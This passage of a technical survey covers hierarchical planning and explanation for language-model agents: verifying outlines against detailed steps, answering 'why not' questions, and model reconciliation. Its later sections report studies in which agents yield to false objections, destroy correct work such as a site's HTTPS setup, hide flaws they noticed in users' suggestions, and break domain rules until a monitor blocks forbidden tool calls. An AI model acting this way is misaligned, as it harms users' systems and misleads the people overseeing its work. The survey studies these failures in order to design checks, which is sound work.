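The property fails in the migration example if the general level includes a choice of where to put the backup. "Copy to the server's disk, then upgrade" looks fine at that level, but no detailed steps can carry it out and leave a backup at the end. Copying to remote storage would work, but the planner has to abandon its outline to find that solution.

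*Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, a later paper by Bacchus and Yang, notes that hierarchies often lack the property in practice. It therefore uses p for the probability that the planner can refine a given abstract plan to the next level. If p is 0.8 and there are three levels to fill in, a planner that commits to one plan at each level reaches the most detailed level with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. When a refinement fails, a planner that can backtrack loses only time, though sometimes a lot of it. In the paper's experiments, abstraction sped up the search only when most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes slowed the search down. An agent that shows its outline to a user before refining it risks more than lost time, because the user may approve a plan that the agent can't carry out.

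In *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, Knoblock (1994) asks whether adding details changes what the general plan has already established. A hierarchy has ordered monotonicity if every refinement of every abstract plan leaves the facts established at the abstract level unchanged. In his example, an architect designing a house plans the layout first, then the framing, then the light fixtures, an order that is useful only if choosing a fixture never requires moving a wall.

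Knoblock's program, ALPINE, finds such hierarchies by assigning a level to each fact, with more general facts at higher levels. Take any action that could help reach the goal, and let e be an effect that makes it useful. For every other effect e′ and every precondition p of that action, the program requires

level(e) ≥ level(e′) and level(e) ≥ level(p).

In the migration, `migrate` is useful because it produces `migrated`, so that fact must be at least as general as the facts about the index, the backup and writes. The other three actions add no constraints because each has one effect and no preconditions. ALPINE could put `migrated` at the top, the backup below it and writes at the bottom. The plan would then grow from "migrate" to "back up, migrate" to all four steps, without undoing anything settled earlier.

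These constraints rule out a hierarchy that plans the backup first and leaves the migration for later, because the migration would wipe the disk. If the backup and the migration are at the same level, the abstract model includes the fact that migrating deletes the backup, so a planner using that model would never produce the faulty outline. An outline written in text can have this fault because the word "upgrade" doesn't specify its effects.

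Knoblock points out that ordered monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists. A planner may still be unable to fill in the details and have to backtrack, so a hierarchy can have ordered monotonicity but lack the downward refinement property.

Both properties describe whole hierarchies, whereas angelic semantics defines each general step by the states that the planner could reach by filling it in. "Protect the data" can lead to a state with a backup on the server's disk or to one with a backup in remote storage. "Upgrade" then destroys the backup on the disk but not the one in remote storage. At least one reachable state therefore satisfies the goal, so the outline can work. The semantics is called "angelic" because it assumes that the planner will make the choice that suits its goal.

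The full set of reachable states is often too large to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The first includes every reachable state and possibly some others. If none of these satisfies the goal, the outline cannot work. The second includes only states that are certainly reachable. If one of these satisfies the goal, the planner has proved, before choosing any detailed steps, that the outline can work. The same method can put bounds on cost. If remote backup costs 2 and local backup costs 1, the outline costs 7 or 8 depending on the choice, and only the version that costs 8 keeps the backup. The planner can then discard another outline that would cost at least 9 whatever detailed steps it used.

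A proof that the outline can work isn't enough for an explanation, because an agent with such a proof might still choose the server's disk. The outline accurately summarizes the agent's plan only if the tests pass for the detailed steps the agent chose. If the agent hasn't chosen them yet, the tests must pass for every choice it might make.

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) comes closest to this use. It defines sound abstractions, which let a planner refine each general step separately without backtracking, and lists explaining low-level behaviour in high-level terms among their uses.

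### Why a text outline has none of these guarantees

All of these results start from a formal model that states every action's preconditions and effects. When a language model writes "Protect the data" followed by a list of steps, both are plain text, and nothing in the process makes them agree. Even formal hierarchies can lack the information needed to check for agreement. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025) notes that in standard hierarchical task network planning, only the methods for breaking down a general task define its meaning. The task therefore has no stated effect to test unless somebody adds one.

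A builder could also ask a language model to write the formal hierarchy, but the evidence is discouraging. *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) compared ordinary PDDL models with models in HDDL, its hierarchical counterpart. A program could parse 33% of the PDDL models and 40% of the HDDL models, but only 20% of the PDDL models and 1.3% of the HDDL models were syntactically valid. The HDDL task was harder because the source material defined the actions explicitly but had no hierarchy, so the language model had to invent one. A builder who starts from a runbook with headings and subheadings might get better results.

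Small error rates are enough to make a long outline unreliable. Consider an outline with three general steps, each of which expands into three narrower steps, and each of those into tool calls. It has 3 + 9 = 12 links between a step and the details beneath it. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole outline is right with probability

0.95¹² ≈ 0.54.

To get the whole outline right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right about 99.6% of the time, assuming errors are independent. That assumption is rough, because one misunderstanding can spoil several links at once. Without it, links that are each right 95% of the time could produce a fully correct outline anywhere from 40% of the time, if no two errors ever occur in the same outline, to 95%, if errors always occur together. If a verifier caught nine out of ten wrong links and the agent repaired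 them correctly, each link would be right 99.5% of the time and the whole outline about 94% of the time, again assuming independence.

### Systems that check how a language model breaks down a task

*ChatHTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2025) builds the effect test into a hierarchical planner. The planner keeps a list of tasks and breaks down the first one using a stored method. If no method leads to a plan, it asks ChatGPT to break down the task, giving it the task's preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions. It then prompts ChatGPT again to match its answer to those actions.

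After every breakdown of a general task into steps, the planner inserts a verifier task, a dummy action that changes nothing and whose preconditions are the general task's effects. If ChatGPT broke down "fly the package to the other airport" but left out unloading the plane, the package would still be on board. The dummy action could not run, and the planner would reject the breakdown. Any plan that ChatHTN returns has passed these checks, so the researchers can prove that it is sound.

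They also insert verifier tasks after breakdowns from their own handwritten methods. Those methods always produced correct plans when used alone, but the researchers were surprised to find that plans could fail once ChatGPT had supplied some of the breakdowns, even if most still came from the handwritten methods. Checking only the parts that a language model wrote is therefore not enough.

The tests covered package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue, with one problem in each domain. The researchers removed methods and gave ChatGPT up to five attempts to fill the gaps. Most tests produced a plan on the first attempt, but two that removed methods for the top-level delivery task needed four and five attempts. When the researchers made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still proposed steps, but the planner correctly returned no plan. The study shows that the checks work, but it used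 too few problems to give a useful estimate of how often ChatGPT's breakdowns are right.

ChatHTN checks a task's effects immediately after that task's detailed steps, so it would accept the faulty migration outline. The planner would back up to the server's disk, check that a backup exists, run the upgrade and check that the new layout is in place, and both checks would pass. Adding a task such as "migrate safely" above both general steps, with the backup among its effects, would fix this. ChatHTN would then check for the backup again at the end, and the plan would fail.

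A language-model agent often has to choose its next step based on what a tool returns, which a fixed sequence of steps can't express. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its plan as a flowchart with conditional branches. Standard procedures such as cancelling a booking become sub-plans, each with a contract listing what the sub-plan needs and what it guarantees. Dafny, an automated program verifier, checks that every tool call satisfies its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that every path obeys the domain's rules. When Dafny checks a plan that uses sub-plans, it uses only their contracts, not their inner steps.

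The contracts made plans much easier to verify. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit when the agent could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write a single plan. Sub-plans also raised the share that passed on the first attempt from 23.3% to 48.5%. Most of the remaining failures with sub-plans were syntax errors, which retries can often fix, while the single plans kept breaking the rules and needed redesigning.

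In the migration example, if the contract for "Upgrade" guarantees the new layout but omits the disk, a check based on contracts cannot detect that the backup is gone. A contract therefore has to include what a step may destroy as well as what it achieves.

A verified plan also didn't ensure that the agent obeyed the rules. In a version with verification and sub-plans but no monitoring during the run, GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations over 50 airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash committed 22. Some plans had passed only part of the verification, and the agent could depart from any plan. Adding a monitor that blocks forbidden tool calls eliminated the violations, and there were still none across 207 tasks and four models. This result depends on the formal rules, which the researchers checked by hand and corrected further while auditing the results.

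Other systems use narrower checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has the planner write a test for each subtask, which either a program or another language model carries out. By design, each test covers only its own subtask, so it can't detect one subtask undoing another. *OSDAG* (2026), which divides work among several robots, accepts a subtask if the robot can reach the object and perform the action, and if the subtasks it depends on exist. A plan could meet all of these conditions and still not achieve what the user asked for. *CAPER* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, has the language model review its own subtasks for contradictions, redundancies and omissions. That review may catch obvious gaps, but it relies on the model's judgment of its own text.

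### True outlines that leave out too much

"Back up, then migrate" passes all three tests in a model with no facts about writes. It is a correct state abstraction, but it leaves out the pause in service. A support manager who had read only this outline would have no warning that customers can't save anything while writes are off. The outline also gives the wrong cost, 4 instead of the full plan's 7.

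Whether a fact is a detail depends on what people want. Knoblock describes a robot that moves boxes between rooms. Normally it can ignore doors while planning, since it can open them along the way. If someone asks it to leave a particular door closed, the state of that door is no longer a detail, and the robot may have to plan a route to reach it. ALPINE handles this by building a new hierarchy for each problem, but it uses only the stated goal. The support manager's concern about the pause isn't part of the migration's goal, so ALPINE would treat writes as a detail.

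A program can find such omissions by comparing the facts that the detailed steps change with the facts that the outline mentions. It has to check the whole run because writes are on at both the beginning and the end. Comparing only the first and last states would reveal the backup, the new layout and the missing index, but not the pause in writes. Listing every change would defeat the purpose of an outline, so a builder can keep a short list of the kinds of changes that every outline must mention, such as interrupted service, deleted data, payments and messages to people outside the team.

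A general step can also leave out a condition. In Soteria's cancellation example, the contract guarantees that the booking is cancelled if the rules permit it and left unchanged otherwise. A plan labelled "Cancel the booking, then refund the customer" could pass verification even when the booking is too old to cancel. The label "Cancel the booking if the rules allow it" would match the contract.

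### Outlines before the run and summaries after it

An outline that the agent writes before acting is a prediction, so a builder has to check it against a task model or simulator. A summary that the agent writes afterwards is a claim about events, so the evidence is in the execution record and the current state of the system. The tests change accordingly:

| Test | Outline before acting | Summary afterwards |
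|---|---|---|
| Effect | Simulate the detailed steps and look for the claimed facts | Find the tool result that shows each fact, or query the system |
| Start | Check that the steps can run from the states the outline allows | Check that each step ran and succeeded |
| Protection | Check that no later step deletes a fact that another step or the goal needs | Query the system again at the end of the run |
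| Omissions | Compare the outline with every change in the simulation | Compare the summary with every call in the record, including failures |

The last query matters in the migration example. The record contains a successful backup, so "I protected the data" appears well supported. Only checking the server's disk after the upgrade would show that the backup no longer exists.

An outline written before the run is a poor substitute for a summary of what the agent did, because agents often depart from their plans or leave them unfinished. When Oota and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4 household tasks, its hierarchical plans averaged about 13 detailed steps, and it completed about 10 of them before its budget ran out. An interface that marks a general step as done when its first detailed step finishes, or when the run ends, would overstate what the agent achieved.

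### When the details change and the outline does not

Agents often replan during a run. Suppose the operations team has approved an outline in which "Protect the data" means a backup to remote storage. The connection fails, and the agent backs up to the server's disk instead. The general step keeps its name, and the new detailed step passes the effect and start tests. But the migration would destroy this backup, as in the earlier version of the plan.

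This is a risk for any system that repairs only the part of a plan that failed. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for household robots, checks each action's preconditions with fixed rules and confines its repairs to the affected subgoal, which avoids disturbing steps that already work. To keep the outline accurate as well, a program should rerun all three tests on the repaired step and then the protection test on the rest of the plan, because the new details may delete something that another step requires or produce something that a later step will destroy.

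A system can detect stale general steps by storing, with each one, the exact list of detailed steps it was last tested against. If the list changes, the interface marks the general step as unchecked until it passes again. Many changes will be harmless; moving the backup to a different remote server, for instance, still matches "Protect the data". If a general step fails, the agent has to change either the details or the outline, and a user who approved the old outline should see what changed.

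He et al. avoid some staleness by updating the plan as results arrive. Their system gives the agent a worklist of the remaining steps and removes branches that no longer apply. For example, if a tool result shows that a customer booked 26 hours ago and the limit for cancelling is 24 hours, the system removes the cancellation branch. The worklist is for the agent, but a builder could use the same updates to refresh what the user sees. During conversations, the system writes a new plan at every turn, which is one reason an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost $0.125, compared with $0.031 without safeguards. On tasks with a single instruction, where one plan was enough, He et al. report a lower cost with their system ($0.033) than without safeguards ($0.045).

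Measures of how well an agent follows its plan can miss this problem. In Oota and colleagues' household tests, agents that revised the remaining plan after each step completed 100% of their planned steps with all three models, presumably because the planned total counts the steps in the revised plans. An agent could therefore score 100% while the user was still looking at the first outline.

A stale outline can also mislead the agent. Liu and colleagues found that periodically reminding coding agents of their plan reduced plan violations and could improve their success rate, but that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. A system that sends such reminders should update the outline first, or it may steer the agent back to steps that no longer fit the task.

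## Answering "why not" questions about an agent's plan

An outline that matches the plan's detailed steps can still fail to satisfy a user who had a different plan in mind. A support manager who learns that customers can't save anything during the migration will ask why the agent doesn't leave writes on. Her question has the form "why A rather than B?", where A is part of the plan and B is the alternative she has in mind, called the foil. Planning researchers answer such questions by having a planner search for a plan that includes B.

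In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues collected 168 questions from 15 people about plans in three scenarios. Of these, 151 compared a decision in the plan with an alternative. Seventy-five of the 151 asked why the plan included an action at all, 35 asked why it used one action instead of another at a certain point, 17 asked why it left an action out, and the other 24 were about order or timing.

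### Turning the foil into a constraint

The foil is expressed as a constraint φ, such as "never stop writes". Combining φ with the task model Π gives a restricted model, Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. A planner solves the restricted model, and a program checks the resulting plan against Π and shows it beside the original plan, with the cost of each. The user can then accept either plan or ask about another foil.

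In Krarup and colleagues' warehouse example, a robot called Tom prepares a shelf and then drives to another shelf, where it has nothing to do. When the constraint forbids that last move, Tom blocks the shelf that a second robot needs and has to deliver the pallet itself, and the plan takes 23.5 minutes instead of 20. The comparison shows that Tom moved to clear the way for the second robot.

To forbid an action, a program adds a fact that is true at the start, makes the action delete it, and requires it in the goal. For "never stop writes", the changed parts of the migration model are:

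```
(:action stop-writes
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (not (writes-on)) (not (never-stopped))
               (increase (total-cost) 2)))

(:init (writes-on) (old-index) (never-stopped) (= (total-cost) 0))
(:goal (and (migrated) (writes-on) (never-stopped)))
```

No action restores `never-stopped`, so any plan that stops writes fails to reach the goal. Without `stop-writes`, the planner can reach only two states, the starting state and the same state with a backup. The `migrate` action can't run in either, which proves that no plan reaches the goal in the restricted model.

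"There is no such plan" is true but doesn't help the support manager much. Krarup and colleagues leave the explanation of unsolvable tasks to other work. A program can find the cause by removing preconditions of `migrate` until a plan appears, as in the earlier "migrate live" example. Here, the cause is that migration can't run while writes are on. In a larger model, two preconditions might each block the foil, and the program would have to remove both to find a plan.

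### When the foil works

Suppose an engineer asks why the agent backs up before stopping writes rather than after. The planner returns a plan with her order, and its cost is 7, the same as the agent's plan. The explanation should state that nothing in the task model favours the agent's order. The engineer may prefer hers because it keeps the backup up to date. Krarup and colleagues allow for preferences that the model leaves out, so a user of their method may finish by rejecting every plan the planner offers.

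The planner can also satisfy a foil in a way the user didn't intend. In the warehouse, a user might ask why Tom didn't prepare shelf 4. The planner adds that action to the start of the original plan, which then takes 23 minutes. A stricter constraint, which requires the action to contribute to a goal, produces a 29-minute plan in which Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and picks it up again. Neither plan fairly tests the user's idea, so the system should ask what the action was supposed to achieve.

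A higher cost doesn't always count against the foil either. Many planners return the first good plan they find, so the second plan may have a higher cost only because the second search went less well. The comparison can show that the foil itself adds the cost only if the planner is optimal.

### When the user only asks "why?"

People often leave the foil unstated. Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. When someone asked why he robbed banks, he replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explained why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the question may have been why he robbed anything at all.

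"Why did you stop writes?" is just as ambiguous. The user may want to know why the agent didn't leave writes on, wait until night, or stop writes to only one table. The question counts above suggest comparing the plan, by default, with one that leaves the action out. The answer should state that comparison: "Leaving writes on wouldn't work, because the migration can't run until they're off." A user who was thinking about the time of day can then see that the agent answered a different question. If testing a foil is slow or expensive, the agent should first ask which one the user means. This default is tentative, because the 15 participants already knew the task model, and users of a language-model agent may ask different questions.

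A program can prepare these default answers by forbidding each step in turn and planning again. This can show that every plan needs the step, whereas deleting the step and running the verifier on what remains can show only that the current plan needs it. For example, if the agent had a second backup tool, deleting `back-up` would break the plan, but a planner would find a new plan with the other tool.

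### An agent with no planner behind it

A language-model agent that plans in text has no task model to restrict. A builder can still test a foil in four ways:

| Procedure | Cost | What it can prove | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its reasons | One reply | Nothing on its own | The model gives a false reason or abandons the plan |
| Rerun the agent with the foil as an instruction | A full run per attempt | That the foil can work, if a run follows it and succeeds | The agent ignores the foil, or fails for an unrelated reason |
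| Try the foil in a sandbox or simulator | Building the copy, then a run per situation | What happens in the situations tested | The copy differs from the real system |
| Write a small task model and solve it | Writing and reviewing the model | That the foil is impossible or costs more, according to the model | The model omits or misstates a rule |

Asking the model is still useful because its reply may include a claim that someone can check. If the model answers that the migration tool won't run while writes are enabled, a program can look that up in the tool's documentation or test it on a copy of the database.

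The task model for a single question can be small. To answer "why not leave writes on?", a builder needs the starting state, the goal, what `migrate` requires and which actions turn writes off. The planner should first solve this model without the foil. If its plan differs from the agent's, either the model is missing something or the agent's plan has a flaw, and the builder should find out which before using the model in an explanation.

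The procedures work best together. The task model shows which fact rules out the foil, and a sandbox run can confirm it. A single tool failure with an error message about the same requirement is better evidence than many failures with no known cause.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

An agent can fail at a foil that would have worked. If it succeeds in one attempt out of five on average, three attempts will all fail about half the time. Even after ten straight failures, a success rate as high as 26% remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level. A true success rate of zero would show only that this agent can't carry out the foil, and another agent or a person might manage it.

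The user's suggestion can itself cause a failure. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions, such as "I think the issue is in...", to tasks from six benchmarks. It left the environments and grading unchanged, so every task could still be solved. On command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, a relative drop of 46.7% and the largest in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 67.9% to 61.7% on the same benchmark. An agent that fails after a user's suggestion might therefore have solved the task without it.

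A successful rerun doesn't show that the agent used the foil. Wu and colleagues also instructed agents to always follow the wrong suggestion when fixing bugs, and the agents still solved 50.2% to 60.6% of the tasks because running the tests helped them correct course. If the support manager's foil is to leave writes on, a program should search the log for a call that stopped writes before it reports that live migration worked.

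Similarly, a planner may run out of time or memory before it has covered every possibility. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies tasks that combine discrete actions with continuous change. No algorithm can decide for every such task whether a plan exists, so when a planner finds none, it is unclear whether one exists. Sarwar's framework therefore includes a separate proof that no plan exists, using bounded reachability analysis to examine the states the system can reach within set limits.

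### Letting a language model question a simulator

When the user hasn't named a foil, a system can also try several alternatives and see which ones matter. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system that does this for simulated self-driving cars. A language model receives the user's question and a description of the traffic, then queries a driving simulator for up to ten rounds. It drafts an explanation after each simulation and combines the results at the end.

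In one scenario, the user asks why car 0 moved into the left lane. The query `remove(1)` takes car 1 out of the simulation, and car 0 then stays in its lane. The query `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` makes car 0 keep to its lane from time step 40, and car 0 then has to slow down behind car 1. The explanation is that car 0 changed lanes to avoid slowing down after car 1 cut in.

A `remove` query shows what influenced the driving program's choice, because the program makes its own decisions in the changed traffic. In a `whatif` query, the simulator overrides the program to show what the alternative would have led to. Trying a live migration on a copy of the database is like a `whatif` query. To learn what influenced the agent, a tester has to change its instructions or tools and let it plan again, as in the runbook test.

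Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios. Five scenarios had ordinary driving, two had a car that behaved irrationally, and three had cars hidden from view. For comparison, each model also explained the scenarios without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account. It also used the explanations to predict each car's goal and next action. (The paper's description lists o1 as one of the five models, but its results are for o4-mini.)

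| Model | Correctness, without → with AXIS | Goals predicted correctly | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

With no explanation, Claude 3.5 predicted 56% of goals correctly, so explanations written without the simulator hardly helped. AXIS raised goal-prediction accuracy for four of the five models. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, so the gain for any one model is uncertain, but the gains across all four are more convincing. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

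The reported correctness gains are probably overstated. For each question, the researchers reported the AXIS explanation from whichever round Claude 3.5 had scored highest on preference and correctness combined, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the average even if the later rounds add nothing. A real user would also receive the final explanation, which may not be the best one.

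It is also unclear whether people would agree with Claude 3.5's ratings. It often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, which people may not want. The preference scores it gave fell for three of the five models when they used AXIS. It seemed to have trouble extracting the goal and next action from the longer explanations of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Gyevnár and colleagues call for a study comparing its scores with those of human participants.

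AXIS did worst when the models didn't choose the right query. In the scenarios with an irrational driver, they seemed to assume that everyone followed the rules, and never tested an irrational action. Simulations can only reveal causes that the queries test, so if the user has named a foil, a system like AXIS should test that foil first and then choose its own queries.

### When the agent gives way instead of answering

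A language model may take a question such as "Why didn't you leave writes on?" as a complaint and drop a correct plan. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?".

Challenges can also lead models to correct mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 71.7%. With a limit of 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy did not improve.

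Whether a challenge helps depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let a be its accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive only if a < c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%. At the same rates, an agent whose plans are right 90% of the time would lose about 8 percentage points from challenges that give no reason. The rates vary by task, however. On a set of science questions, the same model abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and the threshold rose to 93%. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which challenges without a reason broke right answers but didn't repair wrong ones. A builder therefore has to measure both rates for the agent in question.

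An apology is also poor evidence that the agent has changed its plan. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", yet it kept about 80% of its correct answers. A program should compare the plan before and after the challenge and show the user any difference.

An agent that gives in to an objection can do more damage than a chatbot because it may act on the concession. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 365 tasks in which the agent had correct work in place and then received a message blaming that work for a later fault. The agent had evidence that the work was correct but couldn't access the facts needed to settle the matter, so it should have kept the work and asked for more information. Across 14 models, the agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60.1% of runs. In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged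 that a website's security certificate had no replacement, then removed the certificate's configuration and took the site off HTTPS.

Sometimes an agent recognises the problem with a foil but doesn't tell the user. In Wu and colleagues' customer-service tests, the reasoning of three Gemini models noted the flaw in the user's suggestion in 92.1% of runs on average. In 23% to 34% of those runs, depending on the model, the agent never mentioned the flaw to the user. Instructions to watch for misguided suggestions and voice disagreement are easy to add. They reduced the losses in these tests but did not eliminate them.

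Mao and colleagues tested a stricter rule that required an agent to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. Across two models, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed a second time reduced it to 11.9%. Every accusation in the study was false, so these results don't show whether the rules would also make agents reject valid corrections. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) offers a way to measure this by challenging agents both when the user is right and when they are wrong. An agent that concedes to 60% of valid objections and 60% of invalid ones can't tell them apart.

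Having the agent reconsider after each objection may not help. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that feedback loops and reconsideration checkpoints made models yield more than in a single exchange. A safer routine is to keep the plan unchanged while a program tests the foil. If the user only repeats the objection, the test result still holds. If she adds a new fact, such as an upgrade that allows live migration, the program should check it, correct the task model if she is right, and plan again.

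### When the agent never considered the alternative

An agent that plans in text may have written down the first workable plan without considering others. Suppose someone asks why it didn't leave writes on during a migration. If the agent never considered that option, answering "I rejected that because migration requires writes to be off" would misrepresent its reasoning, even though the requirement is real. An honest answer separates what the agent considered while planning from what it has found out since: "I have no record of considering leaving writes on. I've now checked, and migration can't run while they're on."

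For an agent, "My record doesn't mention it" is a safer answer than "I never considered it", because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it. Claims about what a planner considered need similar care. An optimal planner that returns a plan of cost 7 can prove that no plan has a lower cost without building the foil, the plan the user has in mind. The proof shows that the foil doesn't have a lower cost, but not that the planner considered and rejected it.

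What the agent should report next depends on the result of the check:

| Result of the check | What the agent can report |
|---|---|
| The foil can't work | "Leaving writes on isn't possible, because migration requires them to be off." |
| The foil works but costs more | "A second backup would work, but would add 1 to the cost." |
| The foil costs the same | "Stopping writes before the backup costs the same. I have no recorded reason for my order." |
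| The foil is better | "Your order is safer, because the backup can't miss any data. Should I change the plan?" |
| Attempts failed without a proof | "Three trial runs failed, but I don't know whether it's impossible." |

Later explanations can again mix the reasons the agent had when it chose the plan with reasons introduced afterward, because the foil and the test result are now part of the conversation. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes adopted a user's wrong suggestion as if it were their own hypothesis. A system can guard against this by recording when each fact entered the conversation and who supplied it. If someone later asks why the agent chose the original plan, the system can exclude every reason introduced after the choice.

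## Finding and correcting misunderstandings without a complete model

Users often object to a plan because of a mistaken belief, and testing the alternative they propose (the foil) may not reveal which belief is wrong. Model reconciliation finds the mistaken belief by comparing a model of the task with a model of the user's understanding of it, but a language-model agent may have neither model.

What a system can still do depends on which models it has:

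| What the system has | What it can find | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Task model and user model | The smallest correction that makes the plan look best to the user | Whether the task model is right |
| Task model only | Where the user's question conflicts with the task model | What else the user misunderstands |
| Task model drafted by a language model | The same conflicts, relative to the draft | Whether the draft matches the real task |
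| Text only | Contradictions between statements | Whether resolving them is enough |

### A robot with no model of its user

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, presents explanations for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments with daily tasks. The robot has no stored model of the user, so it uses each question as evidence of what the user believes. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the apple?" presumably believes that there is an apple and that the robot can grasp it, so the robot looks for where its own models differ from those beliefs.

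The robot keeps three explicit models. An object database lists the types of object it knows, and a world model lists the objects it currently detects. An action model, with preconditions written in PDDL, sorts actions into those available now and those that are blocked, and records what each blocked action lacks. A language model extracts the action and the object from the question, then searches these models in a fixed order:

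| Step | Where it searches | Finding that ends the search | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object database | The robot doesn't know this type of object | A toy pineapple |
| 2 | Available actions | The robot can do it, so there is no disagreement | Grasping an apple it has detected |
| 3 | World model | The robot knows the type but hasn't detected one here | A purple mug |
| 4 | Blocked actions | The action has an unmet precondition | Pouring from a thermos that the robot doesn't register as grasped |
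| 4 | Blocked actions | The action isn't listed, so the robot hasn't learned it | Cutting an apple |

The robot reaches the last finding when the language model finds no match for the user's wording among the blocked actions. If the model misses a match, the robot will wrongly report that it never learned the action.

Besch and colleagues tested the method on 40 episodes, each with a camera image, a matching world model and a user's question, and ran each episode three times. The robot's answers were correct in 100% of runs about missing objects (13 episodes) and 78.8% of runs about unmet preconditions (11 episodes). Its advice on how to recover from a missing object, such as where to move the wheelchair for a better view, was correct in 78.1% of runs (16 episodes).

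Most of the errors about preconditions came from unusual names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, `ikea_bagganas`, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Accuracy rose to 92.4% when the researchers added definitions of such names. They wrote the definitions after inspecting the failures and tested them on the same 11 episodes, so the gain may be smaller with unfamiliar objects.

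The scores average the judgments of one of the researchers and of Mistral-Small-3.2, which also produced the answers, although its judgments closely matched the researcher's (kappa = 0.91). There was no user study, so it is unknown whether the explanations corrected anyone's beliefs.

The robot's explicit models supply the content of these explanations, and the language model mainly matches words to entries in those models. When the researchers gave the same language model only the image, the question and some general context, its accuracy was considerably lower on all three tests, as expected, since a photograph doesn't show what the robot has recorded about the scene.

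A system with a task model can also represent its uncertainty about the user directly. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, attach a weight to each statement in the user model. A world, meaning one way of making every statement true or false, then has a probability proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of the statements that are true in it).

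Suppose the engineer's model in the migration example has only one entry, "migration can run while writes are on", with a weight of 2. That statement then has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%. A good explanation raises the probability of the claim it supports, such as "writes must stop", and conflicts as little as possible with what she probably believes. With weights, the explainer doesn't need to know exactly what she believes, but someone still has to supply the weights and a correct model of the task.

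### Drafting a task model and correcting it

A language model can write a task model for an agent that lacks one. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the setting and had it write one action at a time in PDDL, adding any new facts it needed to a shared list. GPT-4 then went through all the actions again with the full list, because a fact defined late can matter to an earlier action. For example, it might write the action for taking something out of a cupboard without requiring the cupboard to be open, because it has not yet written the action for opening furniture.

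The PDDL drafts covered 41 actions for a household robot, package delivery and changing tyres. They had 3 syntax errors and 56 factual errors, such as letting the robot pick up an object that had others stacked on it. A validator can find syntax errors. To fix the factual errors, GPT-4 translated the actions into English, a person replied with a correction such as "the item is no longer pickupable after being mashed", and GPT-4 changed the PDDL. This took 59 messages, because the person had to repeat one correction and GPT-4 introduced two new errors.

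With the corrected models, a standard planner solved 95% of the household tasks and 100% of the delivery tasks. GPT-4 solved 15% and 0% when it planned alone, and 48% and 33% when VAL checked its plans against the corrected models. Current language models plan much better than GPT-4 did, so these gaps are out of date. The approach still has the advantage that each correction to an action applies to every later plan.

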